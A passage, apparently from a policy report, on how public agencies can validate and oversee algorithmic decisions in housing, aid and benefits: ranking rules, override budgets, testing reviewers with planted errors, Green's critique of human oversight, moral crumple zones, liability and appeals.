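The rule for sharing out the flats is also a choice. Instead of serving the bands in order, the office could reserve four flats for the top band, three for the middle and two for the bottom. Families in those bands would then have chances of 100, 30 and about 8 percent. Everyone would have some chance, but two families in less need would get flats while seven in the middle band went without. A council or a senior official answerable to it should make that choice openly, with advice from people who have waited for housing. The official should validate the rule before launch by running it on past applicants and checking who moves up or down.

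If a language model does the ranking, the office also has to check that the order is stable. *Beyond Automation* (Pokharel, 2025) summarises a test in which Llama 3, DeepSeek and other models ranked homeless clients in St. Louis. The rankings varied widely between runs and between models, and they matched neither the usual vulnerability scores nor caseworkers' decisions. Those models are far behind current ones, but the test is easy to repeat. If an office ranks the same forty families ten times and the ninth flat often goes to a different family, the office is in effect allocating that flat by an undisclosed lottery.

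#### Why a more accurate score can widen gaps

Buying a more accurate model won't settle the question of who should come first, and it can raise the stakes. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, model two groups whose average risk differs by an amount Δ. A score ranks everyone with an accuracy ρ between 0 and 1, and only people who score above a threshold *t* get help. When help is very scarce, the ratio between the two groups' chances grows roughly in proportion to

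exp(*t* × ρ × Δ)

Scarcity raises *t*, so the same improvement in accuracy has a larger effect when there is less to give. The table applies the model to two groups of equal size, using the gap from the researchers' simulation (half a standard deviation). It shows how many times as likely a member of the higher-risk group is to get help as a member of the lower-risk group.

| Share of people who get help | Rough score (ρ = 0.5) | Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) |
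|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.9 |

A wider gap between groups can be fair. In the US cancer records the researchers analysed, Black patients had a higher average predicted risk of dying within five years than white patients (42 percent against 33). A more accurate ranking would give relatively more Black patients priority for treatment, which is right if the risks are real. The gap is unfair when it comes from something other than need, such as one group having fuller records.

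Moon and colleagues suggest that caseworkers' discretion, even if it does harm in individual cases, adds noise that gives lower-ranked groups some chance of getting help. They tested this by adding random noise to scores and did not observe any caseworkers. Even if they are right, this is a weak reason for human override, because an office that wants to give families near the cutoff a chance can draw lots among them. A lottery treats those families alike, while a caseworker's inconsistency may favour the same people every time.

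### A limited number of overrides

When help is scarce, a caseworker can't override the ranking every time she sees a better use for a place, because places run out and managers may object if she overrides it too often. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem by giving a caseworker *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period, two households need the same place, and the default gives it to the worse-off one. If the other household would benefit more, the caseworker can override the default and gain the difference in benefit, or keep the override for later.

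The best policy is to override when today's gain is at least the value of keeping the override. If *V*(*n*, *k*) is the total benefit she can expect from *n* remaining periods with *k* overrides in hand, then with τ periods left, counting today, the threshold is

*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

This is the difference between what she can expect from the remaining periods with the override and without it.

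The simplest example has two periods and one override (*T* = 2, *K* = 1). Suppose half of all cases offer a gain, and those gains average 6. In the last period she has no reason to save the override, so she will use it on any gain. Saving it for that period is therefore worth 3 on average (half of 6), which is the threshold in the first period. She should override for a gain of 5 and wait if the gain is 2.

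How often she overrides depends on how the gains are spread. Suppose two offices have the same threshold of 3 and the same average gain of 6. In the north office every gain lies between 4 and 8, so she uses the override at the first opportunity. In the south office nine gains in ten are worth 2 and the tenth is worth 42, perhaps because a place gets someone away from a violent partner. There she should override in the first period only for a gain of 42. This gives her an expected gain of 4.95 over the two periods, compared with 4.5 if she took whatever came first. Rare large gains favour waiting because using the override on a small gain could leave her without it for the person who needs it most.

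Pokharel and colleagues prove that the rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not their size. If every gain were ten times larger, the threshold would also be ten times higher, so the rate would stay the same. In one of their simulations, making very large gains more common while keeping the average equal cut the chance of an override in the first period from 33 to 28 percent.

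The policy gets the most benefit from a limited number of overrides, but it treats similar people differently depending on when they apply. In the north office, the threshold is 4.5 with three periods left and 3 with two left, so a household with a gain of 4 would miss out on Monday but get the place on Tuesday. The office could defend this when places really are limited, but it would struggle to explain it to the family that came on Monday.

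There is no such defence for entitlements, because the agency owes a correction to everyone who qualifies. If a manager tells benefits reviewers to override no more than 5 percent of recommendations, a reviewer who has reached the limit can't correct any more wrongful denials, and an eligible person goes without money because their case came up too late.

### What caseworkers in St. Louis did

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with homelessness records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers relied on their own judgement, without a formula or algorithm. The researchers trained a short decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the prediction. They focused on emergency shelter and on transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support.

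Overrides shifted towards whichever service had room. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would send someone to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 percent lower. When about six more had left the shelters, those odds were 16 percent higher. This fits the model, since an override has less of a downside when places are open, but it would also fit any theory in which caseworkers respond to scarcity.

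Overrides were also more common early in the week and the fiscal year. The odds were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24 percent lower at weekends. They were higher in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in most other months, and 41 percent lower in December. In the model, using overrides early makes sense when gains are similar in size, as in the north office. But Pokharel and colleagues caution that these patterns are only descriptive. Fewer staff work at weekends, and households that wait until Monday may arrive in a worse state than usual. The data cannot separate these explanations from deliberate choices about when to use overrides.

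In *Discretionary Trees* (2023), an earlier study of the same service, Pokharel, Das and Fowler examined whether overrides did any good. About a quarter of 12,546 placements differed from the tree's prediction. Caseworkers moved 688 households from predicted shelter to transitional housing. The estimated drop in these households' risk of returning to homelessness was larger than for households picked at random from those with the same prediction. Caseworkers moved another 749 the other way, and these households did not seem to lose more than a random group would have. Without access to these estimates, the caseworkers seem to have recognised who would benefit.

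However, the benefits are predictions, and some of the overrides may have followed rules that the tree was too short to capture. A more complex model predicted placements much better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.94 for both services, while the short tree scored 0.76 for shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing. The researchers take this as a sign that caseworkers were consistent, but consistent favouritism would be just as predictable.

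Caseworkers also departed from the tree mostly for less vulnerable households. If a city wants its scarcest housing to go to the people in most danger, some of these overrides worked against its policy, even though they may have prevented more homelessness overall. If an office hasn't decided whether to rank households by need or by how much they would benefit, its caseworkers have to decide for each household.

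### A queue that may not reject anyone

Some designers would limit what the system can do to people instead of relying on a reviewer to reverse its decisions. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes this for humanitarian aid. The system ranks households, predicts how they would fare with help, plans within a budget and builds a queue for human review. It may not reject anyone on its own. A person weights the ranking criteria, can veto any result and makes the final judgement.

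Aid agencies have reason to want such a tool. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 percent in 2025, and that year's humanitarian appeals raised $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. Existing methods also miss many people. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households. In a rural evaluation, it excluded 53 percent of those it was meant to reach.

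AllotNet has learned only from an invented population whose preferences the designer set in advance. It recovered those preferences well, which shows that it can learn a rule built into the data. No one has tested whether its queues would be fair to real families.

The ban on rejection prevents a score from removing a household from the list and leaves reviewers free to move anyone up, but a low-ranked household may still never get help. Suppose 10,000 households ask for help and an agency can help 3,000 a month. Reviewers work from the top and stop when the money runs out. The household in place 7,000 has not been refused, but nobody has reviewed its case and it has received no food. If 3,000 new households that rank higher join the list each month, it will still be in place 7,000 next year. Moon and Guha make the same point formally, showing that under strict ranking everyone below the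 band where resources run out has zero chance of getting help.

This household has been refused under the earlier test for what counts as a decision, because it will go without help unless someone acts. It may be worse off than if it had received a refusal letter, which would have given it something to appeal and a reason to look elsewhere.

People can also lose their place in a queue without anyone deciding to remove them. In Allegheny County, staff have to reach each person on the housing waiting list every 45 days. Anyone they can't reach comes off the list, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. People without a home often lose their phones, so this rule probably removes some of those who need housing most.

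A queue-only design therefore needs rules for the people near the bottom. The agency could set a deadline for a person to review every file, including those with no prospect of help this month, and treat removal from the list as an adverse decision that someone has to validate. Even when there isn't enough food for everyone, reviewing a low-ranked file can reveal that the household belongs near the top. The agency should also tell people roughly where they are in the queue. If reviewers cannot review all 10,000 files, they should read a random sample from the bottom as well as the files at the top, and change the ranking if they keep finding the same mistake.

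### Discretion and favouritism

A reviewer who may depart from a ranking can use facts that the system lacks, but she can also favour people she likes. Nowak cites a meta-analysis in which people favoured their own group by about a third of a standard deviation. Research cited by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban found that people follow algorithmic advice more closely when it fits a stereotype. A reviewer with this bias would override the ranking mostly for applicants who don't fit her stereotype of an undeserving person.

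Allegheny County's housing records allow a comparison between an automated score and a manual process that bypasses it. Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults between 2018 and early 2022. Before August 2020, staff scored people through a long interview that covered topics such as drug use and mental health. White clients tended to get higher scores, and 17.6 percent of them got a place in a housing programme, compared with 14.5 percent of Black clients. After the county switched to the automated score, the rates rose to 23.3 percent for White clients and 19.5 percent for Black clients, but the gap remained.

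White and Black clients got places at similar rates when staff used the automated score. Most of the gap between the two groups came from people whom staff assessed manually with a shorter set of interview questions. Staff had to do this if, for example, the county's records on someone were thin or the person was fleeing domestic violence. They assessed 24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients this way. Of those, 30.0 percent of the white clients and 15.4 percent of the Black clients got a place.

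Prejudice is only one possible explanation. White clients had less information in their records, which made a manual assessment more likely, and they were more often chronically homeless, which affects eligibility. Only 399 people had a manual assessment, and after adjusting for such differences, chance remained a possible explanation.

Allegheny County uses whichever score is higher, so a manual assessment can raise someone's priority but never lower it. This would harm no one else if the help were an entitlement, but on a housing waiting list it pushes back people who did not get a manual assessment, even if every interviewer is fair. Those people were more often Black there.

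In the randomised trial described earlier, *Better Together?*, showing child protection workers an algorithm's prediction seems to have narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children, though workers still decided which families to investigate. The gap may have closed entirely, but the estimate is imprecise. Danish recruiters, by contrast, narrowed the gender gap in an AI's suggestions. Human overrides don't reliably make decisions more or less equal, so an office has to find out what effect its own reviewers have.

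The agency can reduce opportunities for favouritism. Reviewers should not handle the files of people they know. Every family within a few points of the cutoff should get the same second look, whether or not it has a persistent caseworker. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend tracking when staff adjust a decision and for whom, so the agency can notice if one group gets most of the exceptions.

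If officers keep overriding scores for the same reason, the office should change the ranking rule. Suppose the officer overrides the mother's score because a relative's living room is not a stable address. Five other families among the forty are also staying with relatives, and nobody has telephoned them. Overriding only the mother's score gives her a flat and does nothing for the other five. If the office instead corrects how the system scores such addresses and ranks all forty families again, two of the five might rank above her and take the last flats. She would then stay in her sister's living room because those two families had greater need.

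## Checking that the override works and who answers for failures

A housing office can correct its ranking rule when officers keep overriding it for the same reason, but only if the officers notice the mistakes. The override rate is the easiest figure to check because the software already records it, but on its own it proves very little. The three offices in this table each override 2 percent of 1,000 outputs.

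| | Wrong outputs before review | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate system, attentive reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| Accurate system, poor judgement | 20 | 2 | 18 | 36 |

Setting a minimum override rate would not help, because reviewers of a very accurate system could reach it only by changing correct outputs. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator said that year that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, since the law may treat their decisions as solely automated.

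### Inserting known errors

To measure the correction rate, an office has to know which outputs are wrong. It can put test cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary queue. Many airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it.

Suppose the benefits office inserts 50 wrong recommendations and its reviewers change 20 of them. The correction rate is 40 percent, but a different 50 cases would give a somewhat different result. The 95 percent range is

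0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50) = 0.40 ± 0.14

or roughly 26 to 54 percent. With 200 inserted errors and the same rate, it would be 33 to 47 percent. The formula treats the test cases as independent, so the range should be wider if a few inattentive reviewers account for most of the misses.

The office also has to insert correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 50 errors. Suppose two teams each change 20 of the 50 wrong outputs. The first team also changes 3 of 150 correct outputs (2 percent), and the second changes 60 (40 percent). The second team is as likely to change a correct output as a wrong one, so it does no better than guessing. In 1,000 real cases with 50 errors, each team would correct 20, but the first would wrongly change 19 correct outputs and the second 380.

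Three changes in 150 still gives only a rough estimate, with a 95 percent range of about 0.4 to 5.7 percent. That range includes 2.1 percent, the break-even rate given earlier for a system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, so this test can't show whether the first team does any good. Estimating a 2 percent rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 correct cases. Rechecking a sample of real overrides, as suggested earlier, would take less work.

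The tests take little time. If the office adds 40 test cases a week, ten wrong and thirty correct, to its 4,000 real ones, reviewers spend ten hours a week on them in total and the office has its 50 errors in five weeks. But each of its forty reviewers sees only about 13 wrong test cases a year. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 airport screeners in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They found that about 100 images per screener gave a basic level of reliability, if the images were hard enough. They recommend a higher level before a score has consequences for an individual, which took 214 images on average. At 13 a year, a benefits reviewer would need almost eight years to reach even 100. The office can therefore judge the team by inserted errors, but should not discipline individual reviewers because of them.

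Inserted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. The airport screeners found 79 percent of the real items that testers tried to smuggle past them, and a higher percentage of the inserted ones. Screeners who did well on one test tended to do well on the other, so the scores were still useful for comparing screeners.

The choice of errors matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may well have the same difficulty, so some test files should contain a recommendation that ignores a letter in the file. In others, the decisive fact should be missing from the paperwork, and a staff member should play the applicant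 if the reviewer phones. The ICO's guide for compliance staff, *Human review*, suggests a similar exercise called "mystery shopping".

Offices should repeat the tests once reviewers are used to the system. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports experiments in which tools that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance. People who had come to rely on such a tool were worse at noticing its later mistakes, even obvious ones.

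### Keeping test cases away from real people

A realistic test can take a lot of work. At Houston's crime laboratory, a quality division that does no casework has slipped invented cases into the analysts' work since 2015, as *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes. Analysts had completed about 900 test samples by the end of 2018, and the laboratory aims for tests to make up 5 percent of the caseload in most sections.

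The invented cases use fake names and list police officers who have agreed to take part as the people requesting the tests. To avoid linking a real gun to an invented crime, the laboratory fires its test cartridges from guns with no history in the national ballistics database. Analysts still spot some of the invented cases, in part because staff in the quality division wrote more neatly than police officers. One analyst recognised a planted crowbar because its fingerprints were where nobody would hold it. The director pays $10 in coffee vouchers for each invented case an analyst correctly reports, and collects a dollar for each wrong guess.

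The analysts made no mistakes in their first 25 firearms tests. This is not conclusive, because a laboratory with a true error rate as high as 11 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of the same result.

A benefits office should invent its test applicants instead of altering a real person's file. The software must block any letter or payment in a test case, and the office should exclude test cases from its statistics and any data it uses to retrain the system. Tests need more care when help is scarce. A fictional family must be removed from the ranking before officers validate the nine offers, or it could take a flat from a real family. A crisis service should test its counsellors only when extra staff are on duty, so that no real caller waits behind an invented one. Airport screeners take a similar precaution after spotting a projected weapon by examining the bag again without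 it.

### Checking real decisions

Inserted errors measure how reviewers handle mistakes that someone thought of. To find other mistakes, an office can have a second reviewer decide a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the system's output or the first decision. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced this kind of blind verification for firearms evidence. If the benefits office re-reviews 200 decisions and finds eight wrong after a third person settles disagreements, it can estimate that about 4 percent of its final decisions are wrong, with a range of roughly 2 to 8 percent. A second reviewer who reads only the same file will miss unrecorded facts, so she should also phone some of the applicants.

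Time per case can show that no proper review took place, since a reviewer can't read 23 pages in eighteen seconds. A long time proves less, because the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it. Offices should look at refusals and approvals separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager considers the successful candidates' responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An average review time across both groups would hide this difference.

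People who appeal are not representative of everyone who was refused. If 20 of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and ten win, the office learns little about the other 980. A sudden rise in reversals for one type of decision is more useful because it gives the office a reason to examine more of those cases.

Comparing reviewers works best if the office assigns cases at random, so that everyone gets a similar mix. In ten weeks, each of the forty reviewers handles about 1,000 cases. If one reviewer changes two outputs while her colleagues average thirty, the difference is probably not due to chance, but someone still has to read the files to find out who is right.

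Detecting differences between groups of applicants also requires large numbers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a recruitment system that selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, which could count as unfair under a standard set by the provider. Among ten women and ten men, selecting one more woman would close the gap, but among 1,000 of each, chance is very unlikely to explain it. The office should compare override rates between groups in the same way to see whether reviewers make exceptions mainly for one group.

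### When to retrain, redesign or suspend

The ICO expects organisations to set target accuracy rates and tolerances in their test plans. Suppose the benefits office decides that at most 3 percent of final decisions may be wrong. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers wrongly change 2 percent of the correct ones, reviewers must correct at least 78 percent of the errors to stay within the limit. Even the top of the test result's range of 26 to 54 percent is below that, so the office can act without more tests.

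When reviewers fail, the right response depends on the cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for signs that something is wrong, which people can miss because of a poor interface, too little time, inattention, or a lack of training.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One reviewer misses errors that her colleagues catch | Confirm it in her real cases, retrain her and re-review her recent decisions |
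| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error | Redesign the screen, show more evidence or allow more time |
| Reviewers spoil more correct outputs than they fix | Require a second opinion on overrides, or reconsider whether these decisions need review |
| Too many final decisions stay wrong, or one group bears most of the errors | Suspend the system for those decisions |

An office that suspends the system needs another way to decide cases. If staff had to decide all 4,000 cases without the system and spent 36 minutes on each, the office would need 94 reviewers instead of 40. It should therefore decide in advance which cases staff will handle first, and suspend only the part of the system that has failed.

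### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments have the burden of proof backwards. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress human discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask of them.

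An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who signs whatever the system produces. Discretion to override the system gives that person real power, but Green cites many experiments in which people override good advice and follow bad advice. London police officers, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Policies that require meaningful input usually depend on reviewers understanding the system and weighing all the evidence. But explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists after training. Risk scores also lead people to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, without realising it.

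Green also argues that human oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that a court worried about the score's accuracy should have excluded it until it improved. Better reviewers would not fully resolve his objection, because he thinks some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if they were accurate. Effective oversight would only make those uses harder to oppose.

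He proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a system before using it. The agency first asks whether the use should be banned outright. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | People only |
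| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must show by experiment that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing laypeople first, then the staff who would use the algorithm, and monitoring those staff after launch. The agency would have to publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body before using the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.

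In *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists urges US states to ask whether to use AI at all before deciding how to use it.

### Does institutional oversight replace case review?

Green is right to make an agency prove that its own reviewers can oversee an algorithm, though his reading of the evidence may be too pessimistic. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) calls the research mixed and tries to identify the conditions under which oversight works. Green himself cites the Allegheny hotline workers, who overrode many faulty scores, and law students have since caught most of a language model's mistakes. These results refute the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't show that a particular office's reviewers can.

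Approval before launch can't deal with facts about one person, and even a system that deserved approval will get some cases wrong. A council can reject a housing score or demand a better one, but it can't discover that a particular mother is sleeping in her sister's living room.

Green's standard of evidence also applies to his own proposal. He offers no trial showing that public approval leads to better systems, and acknowledges that properly involving the public is still an open challenge. A council might also approve a system that serves most voters well and a small minority badly.

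For most high-stakes decisions, Green's proposal adds to case review. He rejects simply removing human oversight, and his experiments would give an agency the correction and false override rates it needs before launch. The two approaches conflict when a trustworthy algorithm makes a decision that needs little discretion, such as comparing a verified income with a fixed ceiling. Green would let the algorithm decide, and would expect worse results from too much human involvement. Under a strict override requirement, a person would still have to sign. Green has the better argument here, as long as a wrongly refused person can get a quick correction.

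### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person blamed for the failure of a system they barely control to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but here the person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania after operators shut off pumps that were cooling it. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

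In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft instead of flying by hand. They made mistakes that led to the crash, which killed 228 people. But the manufacturer already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other planes.

Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known that it was malfunctioning, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already spent months on them and found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects crumple zones, where operators take the blame for a system's failure, to form mainly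 after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

By that reasoning, a therapy service's reviewer is more exposed to blame than a benefits officer. If a patient dies after the reviewer approves the routine list, reporters will look for a name, and hers is on the record. Wrongful benefit refusals tend to emerge slowly and in large numbers, as in Michigan, so the agency's fault is easier to see. To protect its reviewers, a service should record how many files each reviewer had that day and what her screen showed, along with her name.

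The opposite failure is that nobody answers for the decision. Darapaneni and colleagues say that responsibility should be traceable to a person who understood the system and could influence it. In their example, ration shops in India refused people food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

### Reviewer, agency or vendor

Elish writes about blame rather than legal liability, but a fair division of liability can also start from the question of who controlled what.

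| | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Her attention to one file, within the time she is given | Ignoring evidence she had time to read, or recording a review she did not do |
| Agency | The choice of system, the cut-off, staffing and the evidence on screen | Wrong outcomes, whoever signed them |
| Vendor | The model, its testing and what buyers learn about its limits | Defects, hidden weaknesses and false accuracy claims |

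Green would reduce a reviewer's accountability depending on whether the agency should have used the system and whether anyone could reasonably have overseen it. This does not excuse a reviewer who had half an hour and signed after eighteen seconds. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that it is hard to prove automation bias unduly influenced a particular decision, which makes individual fault hard to establish. Illinois makes therapists fully responsible for the AI's work in their practices, which is fairer to a therapist who chose the tool than to one whose employer imposed it.

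The agency should be the first to compensate the person harmed. The applicant knows which agency refused her but may never learn who built the software, and the agency can negotiate the right to recover money from the vendor. Liability also gives the agency a reason to pay for proper review. In the benefits office, fifteen-minute reviews were worth their extra cost once the average error did about £1,800 of harm. An agency that paid for every error would have the same threshold, but if only one error in ten led to a claim, the average claim would have to reach £18,000 before the longer reviews saved the agency money.

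Suing the vendor directly is easier for an injury than for a financial loss. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defect doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which could help a patient harmed by a defective triage tool, but it doesn't cover a purely financial loss such as a missed benefit.

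However, liability can discourage testing. If an agency measures a correction rate of 40 percent and changes nothing, that result can be used as evidence against it, so an agency may prefer not to test and to say it didn't know about the problem. A law that holds agencies liable should therefore also require them to test their reviewers and publish the results.

### What appeals add

Validation depends on what the office knows, and an appeal lets the applicant correct that information. The refusal letter should therefore list the facts behind the decision. If it says "you have a stable address", a mother who has to leave on Friday can say so in her appeal. She could not have corrected the office during the review unless it had shown her its draft.

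An appeal can also challenge a rule that reviewers have to follow, such as Michigan's wage averaging. A tribunal or court can find the method unlawful and order back payments. Validation doesn't deal with back payments because it takes place before the harm.

Green also objects that appeals put the burden on the person harmed. An office can reduce that burden by accepting appeals by phone and continuing existing payments until the appeal is decided. The appeal should go to someone who took no part in the original decision and can change it.

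The ICO notes that a reviewer should find it relatively easy to identify a mistake in a system of a few written rules, but that machine learning makes meaningful review harder. When someone appeals a decision based on a machine-learning score, the reviewer should therefore decide the case afresh from the evidence instead of trying to work out where the score went wrong.

If an appeal exposes an error that could affect other people, the agency should find and reopen their cases too. Most of these people will not have appealed, and some will have assumed that the computer was right.
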